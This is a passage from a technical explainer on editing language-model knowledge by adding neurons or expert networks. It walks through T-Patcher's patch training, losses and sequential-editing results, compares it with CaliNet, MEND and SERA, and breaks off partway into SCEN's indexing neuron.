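# Adding neurons or expert networks to a language model to store new knowledge: T-Patcher, SCEN and RASE compared

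## What does it mean to correct a language model without changing its weights?

Knowledge editing corrects particular answers of a trained language model without retraining the whole model. A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, and many editing methods change some of those numbers. Other methods leave the existing weights unchanged and store each correction outside them. T-Patcher (2023) adds a neuron for each mistake, SCEN (2024) trains a separate small network for each edit, and RASE (2023) keeps the edits outside the model and retrieves one when a matching question arrives.

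Models need such corrections partly because a correct prediction can become invalid as the world changes, as Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*. Other answers are wrong from the start. In *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) trained BART, a small text-generating model, to answer questions from memory. Its top answer to "What is the capital of Namibia?" was "Namibia" instead of "Windhoek".

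The simplest fix is a lookup table of exact questions and correct answers, which the operator checks before running the model. It fails at the slightest change of wording, as Huang, Shen and colleagues (2023) observe in *Transformer-Patcher*. For example, an entry for "What is the capital of Namibia?" doesn't match "Which city is Namibia's capital?" Retraining on the original data plus the corrected example handles rephrasings far better, but for a model with billions of parameters it takes a great deal of time and money, and users keep getting the wrong answer in the meantime. Training briefly on only the corrected example is quick, but it also changes the model's other answers. When De Cao and colleagues did this to all layers of BART, the edited answer changed every time, but only about 68% of the model's other predictions stayed the same.

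### The feed-forward layer as a memory

To store new knowledge beside the old weights, most methods that add neurons put them in the feed-forward layer. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of blocks. In each block, an attention layer mixes information between token positions, and then a feed-forward layer processes each position separately. A token is a word or a piece of one.

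Let *d* be the hidden size, the length of the vector that represents one position as it moves through the model, and let *h* be the intermediate size, the width of the feed-forward layer on the inside. The classic layer takes an input vector *q* and does two things:

a = Act(q·K + b₁)

FFN(q) = a·V + b₂

K is a matrix with *d* rows and *h* columns, and each column is a "key". Multiplying *q* by K compares the input with every key at once and gives *h* scores, which are high where the input points the same way as the key. The function Act then suppresses the low scores; the common choice, ReLU, sets every negative score to zero. The result is *a*, a list of *h* activations. V has *h* rows and *d* columns, and each row is a "value". The layer's output is the sum of these values, each multiplied by its activation, plus the fixed bias b₂. V is also called the down-projection matrix because it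 maps the wider vector *a* back to size *d*. A neuron consists of one key, its bias and its value.

T-Patcher's edits rely on the layer's output being a sum, with one term per neuron. An extra neuron adds one term, its activation times its value, and leaves the existing terms unchanged. If its activation is zero for some input, the layer's output for that input does not change.

The idea that the layer works as a memory comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They studied a 16-layer model with *d* = 1,024 and *h* = 4,096, which makes 65,536 keys. (*h* is typically four times *d*, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025); Llama-style models add a third, gating matrix and use other ratios.) They randomly chose 160 keys, found the 25 pieces of training text that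 activated each one most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly superficial, and one first-layer key responded to text ending in "substitutes". In the higher layers they concerned meaning, and one key in the last layer responded to passages about television shows. This is a reason to expect an edit in a late layer to still work when a question is rephrased, since two phrasings of a question share their meaning more than their words.

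The evidence on values is weaker. Geva and colleagues converted each value into a ranking of words and checked whether the top word was the one that followed the text that most strongly activated its key. In the upper layers this held for about 3.5% of neurons, which is far more than chance but still a small minority. A typical input also activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual value. So the original model does not store Windhoek in a neuron of its own. An editor who adds a neuron and trains it for a single purpose is storing knowledge more neatly than pretraining does.

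### One edit after another

Until 2023, researchers usually tested one edit at a time, undoing each before making the next. *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) still describes this as the default procedure. It favors methods that store edits, because the store never holds more than one entry and the test doesn't show the drawbacks of a full one.

Sequential editing does not undo one correction before making the next. Huang and colleagues define it with a base model f₀ and a stream of questions. If the current model fₜ₋₁ answers question xₜ correctly, it stays the same, so fₜ = fₜ₋₁. If it answers wrongly, the editor uses fₜ₋₁, the question and the right answer yₜ to produce fₜ. All earlier corrections must also keep working.

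Researchers judge the result by three criteria. Reliability means that "What is the capital of Namibia?" now gives Windhoek. Generality means that "Which city is Namibia's capital?" also gives Windhoek. Locality means that "What is the capital of Botswana?" gets the same answer as before. Improving generality can harm locality, because a test loose enough to recognize every rephrasing of the Namibia question may well accept the Botswana question too.

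Huang and colleagues turned the criteria into five measures, which other early papers took up.

| Measure | Model tested | What it counts | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Just after each edit | Correct answers to the edited input | Reliability |
| Generalization rate | Just after each edit | Correct answers to its rephrasings | Generality |
| Edit retain rate | After the last edit | Correct answers to all edited inputs | Reliability, locality |
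| Training retain rate | After the last edit | Correct answers on a sample of training data, divided by the base model's | Locality |
| Test retain rate | After the last edit | Correct answers on unseen test data, divided by the base model's | Locality |

The two retain rates in the bottom rows compare totals, so a model that loses ten correct answers and gains ten others still scores 1.0. The ratio can also exceed 1, and one fine-tuning baseline reached 1.011 on test data. Retain rates don't count changes from one wrong answer to another, which matters when the base model is weak. The BART-base model in these experiments answered 23.1% of its test questions correctly, so an edit could replace its wrong answers to the other 76.9% with different wrong answers without changing the test retain rate. Yao and colleagues use a stricter measure, locality, which is the share of unrelated predictions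 that stay the same, whether right or wrong. A retain rate of 0.99 in one paper therefore can't be compared directly with a locality of 99% in another.

None of the five measures covers the other facts that follow from an edited one. A person who learns that Windhoek is the capital of Namibia can also say which country has Windhoek as its capital. Yao and colleagues introduced the name "portability" for this kind of transfer. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) complain in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* that many studies still leave it out.

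### The two standard datasets

Early results come mostly from zsRE and FEVER, two datasets built for other purposes. *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (Levy, Seo and colleagues, 2017) introduced zsRE to train systems that extract facts from sentences. Paid annotators wrote about ten question templates, such as "What is x's alma mater?", for each of 120 relations, and filling in the names produced over 30 million examples. Editing researchers use zsRE as a closed-book test, in which the model sees the question without the sentence that contains the answer. The dataset appealed to them because its multiple templates per relation provide rephrasings written by people.

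*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) is a fact-checking dataset of 185,445 claims based on Wikipedia, such as "Fiji's largest island is Kauai". Annotators wrote and altered the claims and labeled each one as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The version used for model editing has a yes-or-no label, so an edit flips a single bit, which is much easier to store than the name of a city.

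De Cao and colleagues turned both sets into editing tests. They produced rephrasings by back-translation (machine-translating a sentence into another language and back). Their edits were artificial, since they flipped the FEVER label or picked one of BART's lower-ranked guesses as the new "right" answer. Huang and colleagues kept the rephrasings but edited only real mistakes, which is closer to what an operator faces. They held back 10,496 FEVER claims for a BERT-base classifier (110 million parameters) and 5,317 zsRE questions for BART-base (139 million), and split each set into 20 streams. The base model made an average of about 63 mistakes per FEVER stream and 139 per zsRE stream.

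The rephrasings are a weak point. On zsRE, De Cao and colleagues found that their edited model did better on human rephrasings (92.1%) than on back-translated ones (86.5%), and suspected that back-translation sometimes changed the meaning. *Robust and Scalable Model Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) reports a hand check of 128 samples in which more than a quarter of the FEVER editing examples had the wrong label. Thorne and colleagues found only 4 wrong labels in 227 when they checked their original dataset, so most of the errors were probably introduced when it was converted for editing. A difference of a few points between generality scores on FEVER may therefore mean very little.

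### Where the new knowledge can go

A correction can be stored in changed weights, in added parameters, or in text outside the model that a retrieval system puts in front of the question. Researchers classify these methods differently. Ren and colleagues count two families that change weights, one that adds parameters and one that uses an external memory, which may hold text, vectors or small models. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, group added parameters and stored text together under "external memorization". *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026) does not count retrieval as editing. These labels matter less than the computation each method needs. Text is easy to read and revise, but the model has to process the retrieved tokens again for every question. Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Towards In-Parameter Memory Augmentation for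 Large Language Models*, give this as a main reason to hold reusable knowledge in parameters.

One drawback of adding parameters is that the model grows. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards LifeSpan Cognitive Systems*, warn that storing knowledge in extra neurons may inevitably lead to "ever-growing parameters" over a system's lifetime. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* raises a similar criticism of T-Patcher and related methods, and adds that they do not remove outdated entries. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) notes that storing edits externally also requires finding the right one. These are remarks in reviews of earlier methods, and how fast the problems grow depends on the design.

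Dong, Dai and colleagues introduced a forerunner of these methods, CaliNet, in *Calibrating Factual Knowledge in Pretrained Language Models* (2022). They froze the language model T5 and ran a second, much narrower feed-forward layer beside the last one in its decoder, the part that generates text, then added the two layers' outputs together. To correct 100 wrong facts, they used a layer of 64 neurons, which the paper calls memory slots. In T5-base, whose internal vectors have length *d* = 768, this adds about 98,000 weights to the original 220 million. They trained the slots on all the facts together, with several phrasings of each, and tested them on phrasings held out of training.

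With 100 facts, CaliNet raised exact-match accuracy from 0.6% to 81.7%. Continuing to train all 220 million weights on the same data reached 87.3% but made the model worse at predicting ordinary masked text, whereas CaliNet did not. With 1,000 facts and 256 slots, CaliNet's accuracy fell to 71.2%, and increasing the slots to 3,072 raised it only to 73.1%. Part of that drop is due to the task itself, since accuracy also fell, to 78.2%, when all the weights were trained. With 5,000 facts, CaliNet still corrected more than 60%.

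CaliNet's success did not carry over to GPT-J, a larger model with 6 billion parameters. When Yao and colleagues tested it there on zsRE, reliability was 22.7%, generality was 0.1%, and only 12% of unrelated answers stayed the same. Freezing the old weights therefore does not guarantee locality. The added neurons must also stay inactive on unrelated inputs, but CaliNet trained them only on the facts to be corrected, with no examples of inputs that should leave them inactive.

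Later methods use more elaborate ways to make that decision, and their descriptions use three terms from the wider field. A LoRA adapter is a small trainable addition to a weight matrix W, which becomes W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices and the inner dimension they share is the rank. For a square W of width 4,096 and a rank of 8, the adapter has 65,536 parameters, compared with almost 17 million in W. An expert is a network, or part of one, that runs only for the inputs sent to it. Routing is the step that sends each input to an expert or to none.

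All such methods differ in what they store for each edit, how they determine whether a stored edit applies to an input, and what the model computes when it does. The lookup table stores a question with its answer, applies the edit only when the input matches the question character for character, and then needs no computation from the model. CaliNet trains one layer on all its facts together, so each edit is stored as a share of that layer. The activations determine whether an edit applies, and the model computes every slot for every token, even when the question has nothing to do with Namibia.

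## How does T-Patcher correct a mistake with one added neuron?

T-Patcher, short for Transformer-Patcher, trains each new neuron on one mistake and on a large sample of other inputs, on which the neuron should do nothing. CaliNet, by contrast, trained its extra neurons only on the facts they should correct. Huang and colleagues, who developed T-Patcher, call each new neuron a patch. A patch has a key, a bias and a value, like the neurons already in the layer. T-Patcher trains only these numbers and leaves the base model's weights unchanged.

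### One more term in the sum

Write kₚ for the patch's key, bₚ for its bias and vₚ for its value. When an input vector q reaches the layer, the patch computes a score, q·kₚ + bₚ, and the activation function turns this score into an activation:

aₚ = Act(q·kₚ + bₚ)

The layer's output was already a sum over neurons, so the patch contributes one more term:

FFNₚ(q) = FFN(q) + aₚvₚ

The key and the bias determine which inputs the patch affects, and the value determines how the patch changes the model's output for those inputs. To correct the Namibia question, the key has to produce a high score when the model is about to name the capital, and the value has to make "Windhoek" more likely and "Namibia" less likely.

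If the layer uses ReLU, a patch with a negative score leaves the output unchanged. BERT-base and BART-base, the two models in the original experiments, use GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU that turns negative scores into small negative activations, so the patch still changes the output slightly. At a score of −3, for example, the activation is about −0.004.

### Why the patch goes in the last layer

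T-Patcher puts every patch in the feed-forward layer of the last block (in BART, the last block of the decoder). After that layer, the model only converts the resulting vector into an answer. No later block can cancel the correction, so a suitable value can move the output to any answer the editor wants.

A patch in the last layer also changes the prediction only at the position where it fires, because the attention layer in that block comes before the feed-forward layer. A change in a lower layer passes through the attention layers above it, so it can alter the predictions for other tokens. Training also takes less compute, because the editor can compute the output of all the lower layers once and reuse it.

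Huang and colleagues checked this choice on zsRE by patching each of BART-base's six decoder layers in turn. Patches in the bottom two layers did not produce working edits. From the third layer to the sixth, the generalization rate rose from 0.74 to 0.81, while the other measures changed less. This fits Geva and colleagues' finding that upper-layer neurons respond more to meaning than to wording.

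### One patch per wrong token

T-Patcher needs one patch to correct a classification mistake. The BERT classifier labels a FEVER claim using the vector at a single position, the marker at the start of the text, so a wrong label comes from a single input to the last feed-forward layer.

A model that generates text predicts each token separately, from its own input vector, so T-Patcher adds one patch for each wrongly predicted token, up to five per edit. It counts the wrong tokens under teacher forcing, where the model is given the correct preceding tokens at every step, even if it would have generated different ones.

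Suppose the model splits "Windhoek" into the tokens "Wind" and "hoek". It first predicts "Namibia" instead of "Wind", which is one mistake. With teacher forcing, the editor then supplies "Wind" anyway and checks the next prediction. If that is "hoek", the model can already complete the word, and the edit needs only one patch. Without teacher forcing, the model would continue from "Namibia", and its second token wouldn't show whether it could complete "Windhoek".

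The procedure also works when the model generates the answer without being given the correct tokens. If every token of the answer is the top prediction given the correct tokens before it, a model that always outputs its top prediction will produce the whole answer.

### Training the patch

Four losses pull on the patch during training. Write s(q) for the patch's score on an input q, and qₑ for the input vector at the position of the mistake. The total loss is

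l = lₑ + lₐ + 10(lₘ₁ + lₘ₂)

The edit loss lₑ is the model's ordinary training loss on the right answer, which falls as "Windhoek" becomes more probable. By itself this loss has a weakness. If the patch's activation on the mistake drops to zero, changing the value no longer changes the output, and training with ReLU gets stuck. The activation loss prevents this by rewarding a high score on the mistake:

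lₐ = exp(−s(qₑ))

The activation loss is about 20 at a score of −3, 1 at a score of 0 and 0.37 at a score of 1. T-Patcher initializes the key to qₑ/|qₑ|², the input vector divided by its squared length. The dot product of qₑ and this key is exactly 1, so even before training begins, the patch responds to the mistake it is meant to correct. The entries of the value start as random numbers between 0 and 5, large enough to outweigh the layer's existing values.

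The other two terms, which form the memory loss, keep the patch inactive on other inputs. Before editing, Huang and colleagues ran the base model on 40,000 training examples and saved the vectors that reached the last feed-forward layer. These saved queries represent all the inputs the edit should not affect. The editor adds to them with each edit, so later patches are also trained to stay inactive on earlier edits. Nothing below the patches changes, so the saved queries stay exact however many patches the layer receives. The editor can therefore compare a key with all 40,000 queries in one matrix multiplication, whereas saved text would have to be run through the model again.

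At each training step, T-Patcher finds the 1,000 saved queries with the highest scores and averages over them:

lₘ₁ = average of exp(s(qᵢ) − β)

lₘ₂ = average of exp(s(qᵢ) − s(qₑ) − γ)

The first term should keep the scores of saved queries below a threshold β, which is −3 for GELU and 0 for ReLU. The second should keep them at least γ below the edited query's score, where γ is 3 for GELU and 0 for ReLU. Only the highest-scoring query matters for either goal, but averaging over the top 1,000 makes training more efficient. Averaging over all 40,000 would dilute the effect of the few queries that score too high, because most already score low enough.

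In effect, β sets the weight of the first loss term relative to the others, rather than a strict threshold on the scores. Since exp(s − β) equals exp(−β) times exp(s), subtracting β only multiplies the term by a constant, about 20 when β is −3. The penalty therefore doesn't begin or end at −3. A saved query with a score of −5 still adds a little to the loss, and one with a score of −1 adds more, but a score of −1 can still occur if the other losses outweigh this term.

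The same is true of the margin. The published formula subtracts γ, although requiring s(qₑ) to exceed s(qᵢ) by at least γ would lead one to add it. Either sign pushes the patch's scores in the same directions and changes only the weight of the term, by a factor of about 400 when γ is 3 and not at all when γ is 0. For a single patch, the second term is the activation loss multiplied by the first memory term and a constant. It pushes the edited query's score up and the saved queries' scores down, and it pushes hardest when the edited query's score is low and the saved queries' scores are high.

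Neither term constrains the patch on inputs outside the saved set. If the 40,000 examples contain nothing like the Botswana question, nothing in the training directly keeps the Namibia patch inactive on it.

### A patch in two dimensions

In a small example with ReLU, every vector has two entries, and the layer's output is the scores for the answers "Namibia" and "Windhoek", in that order. The question that the model gets wrong reaches the layer as q = (2, 0). The base model's output is (1, 0), so the model answers "Namibia".

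The initial key is (2, 0)/4 = (0.5, 0). With a bias of zero, it gives the edited question a score of 1, as intended. It also gives 0.95 to a rephrasing at (1.9, 0.1) and 0.75 to an unrelated question at (1.5, 1), so the patch would fire three-quarters as strongly on the unrelated question as on the edited one.

Suppose training then moves the key to (2, −1) and the bias to −3.

| Input | Score | Activation |
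|---|---|---|
| Edited question (2, 0) | 4 − 0 − 3 = 1 | 1 |
| Rephrasing (1.9, 0.1) | 3.8 − 0.1 − 3 = 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Unrelated question (1.5, 1) | 3 − 1 − 3 = −1 | 0 |

If the value is (−1, 2), the output for the edited question becomes (1, 0) + 1 × (−1, 2) = (0, 2), and the answer changes to "Windhoek". If the rephrasing also started from (1, 0), its output becomes (0.3, 1.4), which also gives "Windhoek" but by a smaller margin. The output for the unrelated question does not change.

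The patch can fire without changing the answer. With an activation of a, "Namibia" scores 1 − a and "Windhoek" scores 2a, so "Windhoek" wins only if a is greater than 1/3. A looser rephrasing at (1.7, 0.2) has an activation of 0.2, which gives scores of 0.8 and 0.4, so the answer is still "Namibia".

The example also shows that a patch fires on every input on one side of a straight line, here 2x − y = 3, not just on inputs close to the edited one. The input (4, 0) is far from (2, 0) but has an activation of 5. In BART-base the line becomes a flat boundary through a 768-dimensional space, and one side of it may contain many questions unrelated to Namibia. Only the saved queries push the boundary into a useful position.

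### How well the edits hold

Huang and colleagues tested the method in 2023 on the 20 FEVER streams and 20 zsRE streams described earlier and then joined each set into one long run.

| Model, data and run | Base model's mistakes | Success | Generalization | Edit retain | Training retain | Test retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, FEVER, average of 20 runs | about 63 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
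| BERT-base, FEVER, one long run | 1,231 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| BART-base, zsRE, average of 20 runs | about 139 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| BART-base, zsRE, one long run | 2,766 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.912 | 0.948 |

In the short runs, T-Patcher corrects nearly every mistake, keeps nearly every correction and barely changes overall accuracy. Its generalization rate is lower, at 0.82. The patch trains on a batch of eight copies of the edited example, with no rephrasings, so any generalization comes from the base model, which gives different phrasings of a question similar vectors by the last layer.

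Fine-tuning preserved far fewer earlier corrections. Training all of BART-base's weights on each mistake, with a KL penalty for changing its output probabilities on other inputs, corrected every zsRE mistake at first. By the end of the short runs, only 39% of those corrections remained.

MEND and KnowledgeEditor (De Cao and colleagues) did even worse. Both use a second network trained to turn a mistake into a weight change. Each worked for the first few edits and then stopped producing valid ones, with overall success rates of 0.41 and 0.09 on zsRE. Huang and colleagues attribute the failure to training the second network on the base model's original weights, which differ from the model's current weights after several edits. T-Patcher avoids this problem because it trains each patch from scratch inside the current model.

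The closest competitor was SERA, a simplified version of the retrieval-based editor SERAC from Mitchell and colleagues' 2022 paper. SERA stores a list of edits, uses a trained classifier to check whether a new question matches one of them, and returns the stored answer if it does. It generalized better than T-Patcher, at 0.89 on FEVER and 0.90 on zsRE, but its test retain rates were only 0.916 and 0.901. In the long zsRE run, SERA needed 3,558 edits, more than the 2,766 mistakes the base model had made on the same questions, because its false matches created new errors.

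T-Patcher needed 998 edits on FEVER and 2,308 on zsRE, fewer than the number of mistakes the base model made, because patches for earlier questions had already corrected some later ones. This improvement did not extend to the zsRE test set, where accuracy fell. Huang and colleagues point to the difference between the edit and test questions as a reason. Before any editing, BART-base answered 47.9% of the edit questions correctly but only 23.1% of the test questions, so the edit questions are evidently closer to what the model learned in training. The researchers add that the patches may slightly overfit the edited examples.

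In the long zsRE run, a training retain rate of 0.912 means that BART-base's accuracy on the sampled training questions fell from 56.6% to about 51.6%, while its accuracy on the test set fell from 23.1% to about 21.9%. It also learned the correct answers to more than 2,200 questions from the stream. Fine-tuning with the KL penalty kept slightly more of the old accuracy in its own long run (retain rates of 0.936 on the training questions and 0.974 on the test set) but only 14% of its edits.

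### What the memory loss contributes

Huang and colleagues repeated the short runs with the memory loss changed or removed, to find out which parts of the training matter. The differences were clearest on zsRE.

| Patch training, BART-base on zsRE | Success | Generalization | Edit retain | Training retain | Test retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
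| Without the second memory term | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.991 | 0.984 |
| KL penalty instead of the memory loss | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.481 | 0.710 |
| No memory loss | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.069 | 0.154 |

Without the memory loss, the model kept only 7% of its correct answers on training questions after patches for about 139 mistakes were added, even though its original weights were unchanged. CaliNet failed in the same way on GPT-J, but here the model is smaller and the cause is known.

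The generalization rate instead rose from 0.82 to 0.94. A patch that fires on almost everything also fires on rephrasings, and the measure tests each edit immediately, before later patches can interfere. The 0.82 therefore partly reflects the chosen strength of the memory loss. Weakening that loss could raise generalization, but it would damage answers to unrelated questions. Saving fewer queries had a similar effect. When Huang and colleagues reduced the number from 40,000 to 5,000 on zsRE, generalization rose slightly and the success and retain rates fell slightly. These small changes suggest that, at least on this dataset, a few thousand queries already cover most of what the patches should not fire on.

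The first memory term provides most of the protection for other answers. Removing the second mainly lowers the success rate, by about five points on both datasets. This is expected, since the second term also raises the edited query's score.

The KL penalty performed well on FEVER, with retain rates of 0.99 or more, but badly on zsRE. It acts on the model's output, so it affects the patch only indirectly, and it tended to turn patches off altogether. On zsRE, patches trained with it had an average activation of 1.12 on the mistakes they were meant to fix, compared with 6.78 for the full method.

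Updating the saved queries during the run mattered less. With a fixed set, the edit retain rate on zsRE fell from 0.99 to 0.97, and the training retain rate rose from 0.997 to 0.999.

### When several patches fire together

Each patch has its own key, bias and value, so a new edit can't overwrite an old one. The patches still share an output. With n of them in the layer, the result is

FFN(q) + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

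and every patch with a nonzero activation changes the answer.

The two-dimensional example shows two ways this can go wrong. First, weak activations can add up. Suppose the model correctly answers an unrelated question with the scores (1, 0), and two patches, both with the value (−1, 2), fire on it with an activation of 0.2 each. One patch alone would change the scores to (0.8, 0.4) and leave the answer unchanged, but both together change them to (0.6, 0.8), which flips the answer. Second, one patch can undo another's correction. If a second patch with the value (2, −1) fires at full strength on the Namibia question, the corrected scores of (0, 2) become (2, 1), and the model answers "Namibia" again.

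T-Patcher's training guards against some of these cases better than others. It discourages a new patch from firing on the saved queries of earlier edits. An older patch may fire on the newly edited question, but it is already in the model while the new patch trains, so the new patch's value can compensate for it. Only the random sample of saved queries protects rephrasings of earlier edits and unrelated questions.

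On zsRE, patches had an average absolute activation of 6.78 on their own mistakes, 0.00 on earlier edited questions and 0.10 on randomly chosen mistakes from the test set. An activation of 0.10 is harmless for one patch, but about 68 patches with that activation would together match the strength of one patch firing on its own mistake if their values all pointed the same way. The values normally point in different directions and partly cancel, which is presumably why the short runs show so little damage.

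The long zsRE run had far more patches. It enlarged BART-base by 4.5%, which works out to roughly 4,000 patches, or fewer than two per edit. The layer originally had 3,072 neurons, so most of its neurons were patches by the end. The edit retain rate was 0.97, but the training retain rate had fallen to 0.912. The model kept its answers more often on questions whose queries the editor had saved than on questions the editor never sampled.

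BERT-base showed no such decline after 998 edits on FEVER, but it had only about a quarter as many patches. Small disturbances also rarely flip a yes-or-no verdict, whereas a zsRE answer counts as wrong if any one of its tokens changes. The FEVER result is therefore weak evidence that a text-generating model could take a thousand edits without harm.

None of the five measures tests rephrasings after the last edit, so a patch added as edit 2,000 could break a rephrasing of edit 10 without lowering any of the scores.

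*MEMOIR* (2025), which introduces a later editing method, classifies T-Patcher as a method that trains parameters for its edits. According to the paper, such methods generalize better than those that store fixed activation patterns, but newer updates can still disturb older ones as editing continues. For T-Patcher, the disturbance to the edited questions themselves was small, about 3% after 2,308 edits. Huang and colleagues nevertheless recommend using patches only temporarily and retraining the model from time to time to replace them.

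### Larger models and harder questions

BERT-base and BART-base were small models even in 2023. Later that year, Yao and colleagues tested T-Patcher on two larger models, editing one fact at a time. On zsRE, it worked well with GPT-J, scoring 97.1% for reliability, 95.0% for generality and 96.2% for locality. With T5-XL (3 billion parameters), it scored 30.5% for reliability, 30.5% for generality and 77.1% for locality.

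They suggest that the cause is T5's architecture. T5 has an encoder that reads the question and a decoder that writes the answer. T-Patcher adds its neurons to the decoder, and the encoder may still hold the old fact. This can't be the full explanation, because BART has the same two-part design and T-Patcher corrected almost all of BART's mistakes. The patch's initial value, the loss weights and the threshold were chosen on BERT-base and BART-base, and may not suit T5-XL.

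Yao and colleagues also used CounterFact, a dataset of false statements that the editor has to make the model accept. On this dataset, T-Patcher's reliability on GPT-J was 100%, but its locality was only 8.4%. The unrelated questions used to test locality come from a separate collection of search queries for zsRE, but for CounterFact they concern facts of the same kind as the edited one. In the running example, that would be a question about Botswana. A boundary that separates the Namibia question from general trivia may well leave the Botswana question on the same side as the Namibia one.

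It is unclear how bad the problem is. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing*, measured a locality of 87.8% for T-Patcher on the same model and dataset. Their test is more lenient because it accepts an answer token that is among the model's top five predictions, but that alone seems unlikely to explain a gap of almost 80 points. Differences in how the two groups set up the method probably matter too.

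Both groups also tested whether a patch changes anything beyond the edited question. On GPT-J, Yao and colleagues found that T-Patcher correctly answered 96.7% of questions that referred to the subject by another name, the best result of the seven methods they compared. It correctly answered 33.6% of reversed questions, such as which country has Windhoek as its capital, and 3.1% of questions that needed one further step of reasoning. In one example of the latter, they change the university a man attended, then ask which city he lived in as a student.

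A likely reason is that the patch is in the last layer. There it can only push the output toward particular words, and no later layer can use the new fact to work out something else. ROME, which changes weights in an earlier layer, reached 50.9% on the same questions. Editing an earlier layer doesn't guarantee success, though, because fine-tuning the same layer as ROME gave only 1.3%.

Chen and colleagues found similar limits in newer models. They tested T-Patcher on four models, the largest being Qwen3-8B, and also measured how often the unedited model already gave the desired answer to the related questions. Two of their datasets go beyond rephrased questions. UniEdit covers facts from 25 fields and combines rephrasings with reversed and multi-step questions, and MQuAKE consists of multi-step questions whose answers depend on an edited fact.

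| Dataset (Qwen3-8B, 2025) | Reliability | Generality before editing | Generality with T-Patcher | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 88.7% | 38.0% | 86.8% | 94.7% |
| CounterFact | 88.9% | 2.3% | 27.3% | 79.8% |
| UniEdit | 87.6% | 45.7% | 49.2% | 92.7% |
| MQuAKE | 85.8% | 25.0% | 25.3% | not tested |

These generality scores are also lenient, because they count a token as correct if it is among the top five predictions. Even so, T-Patcher makes a large difference only on zsRE and CounterFact, where the related questions are rephrasings, and its CounterFact score is still low. On MQuAKE, patching did not improve Qwen3-8B's score and lowered GPT-J's from 26.4% to 14.0%.

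## How does SCEN give each edit its own expert network?

SCEN stores each edit as a complete replacement for one weight matrix and uses at most one of these replacements for any question. T-Patcher's layer adds up every patch that fires, so patches can interfere with each other's answers. Yao, He and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Model Editing via Customized Expert Networks*, avoid this by first training an expert to give the right answer, then training an indexing neuron to recognize the question. T-Patcher trains for both tasks together. They revised the SCEN paper in August 2024, adding T-Patcher to the comparison and testing variants of the method, but the expert's design and SCEN's main scores stayed the same.

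### Stage one: training the expert

SCEN works in a single feed-forward layer. The layer's output is u·V, where u is its intermediate vector and V is its down-projection matrix. For each edit, SCEN copies V, freezes every other weight in the model, and trains the copy on the edited question and its answer. It then stores the trained copy as Vₜ, where t is the edit number, and puts the original V back in the layer.

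An expert can change all h of the layer's values at once but, unlike a patch, adds no key to the layer. In Llama-2-7B, h is 11,008 and the hidden size is 4,096, so an expert has about 45 million weights. One expert also covers the whole answer, no matter how many of its tokens the base model got wrong.

Only SCEN's second stage protects other answers from the edit. Keeping the Windhoek expert in the model permanently would amount to ordinary fine-tuning of one matrix, with the usual side effects.

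### Stage two: training the indexing neuron

The indexing neuron for edit t is a list of h weights, wₜ. It reads the same vector u that the expert will multiply, at the last token of the question, and turns it into an activation between 0 and 1:

a = sigmoid(u·wₜ)

The sigmoid function maps large negative scores to values near 0 and large positive scores to values near 1. A neuron whose score for a question is zero still has an activation of 0.5.

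In the zsRE experiments, each question is placed between markers for the start and end of the user's turn, so the last token is probably the end marker, which is the same for every question. Whatever distinguishes the Namibia question from the others at that position must have come through the attention layers.

The neuron is trained with three losses. Here aₜ is the neuron's activation on its own question, and aᵢ is its activation on the question of an earlier edit i. The averages are over all t − 1 earlier edits.

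activation loss = exp(−aₜ)

deactivation loss = average of exp(aᵢ + α)

margin loss = average of exp(aᵢ − aₜ + β)

total loss = activation loss + m × (deactivation loss + margin loss)

The activation loss raises the neuron's response to its own question, the deactivation loss lowers its response to earlier questions, and the margin loss does both. The number m sets the balance between them. Yao, He and colleagues set α to 0.7 and β to 0.3 and call them penalty values.

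Like the constants in T-Patcher's memory loss, both look like margins but act only as weights. The constant α multiplies the deactivation loss by exp(0.7), about 2.01, and β multiplies the margin loss by exp(0.3), about 1.35. If E is the average of exp(aᵢ) over the earlier edits, the total loss is

exp(−aₜ) + m × (2.01E + 1.35E × exp(−aₜ))

A real margin would need a term like max(0, aᵢ − aₜ + 0.3), which falls to zero and stops affecting training once aₜ exceeds aᵢ by 0.3.

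### What the neuron learns from

The choice of negative examples matters more than these constants. T-Patcher trains each patch against 40,000 saved queries from ordinary training data, whereas SCEN trains each neuron only against the questions of earlier edits. The number of negative examples therefore grows from none for neuron 1 to 999 for neuron 1,000. With no negative examples, the two averages are empty and neuron 1 can learn only to fire. SCEN never retrains old neurons, so neuron 5 never trains against the question of edit 900.

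SCEN also averages over all earlier edits, whereas T-Patcher averages only over the highest-scoring queries. At edit 1,000, the earlier question most likely to cause confusion therefore has a weight of only 1/999 in SCEN's average.

With plain gradient descent, a step on the activation loss adds a multiple of the edited question's vector u to the neuron's weights wₜ, while the other two losses subtract multiples of the earlier questions' vectors. Apart from its starting values, the trained wₜ is therefore a multiple of u minus multiples of the earlier vectors, so the neuron's score on a new question largely measures how similar that question's vector is to u.

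### Choosing one expert or none

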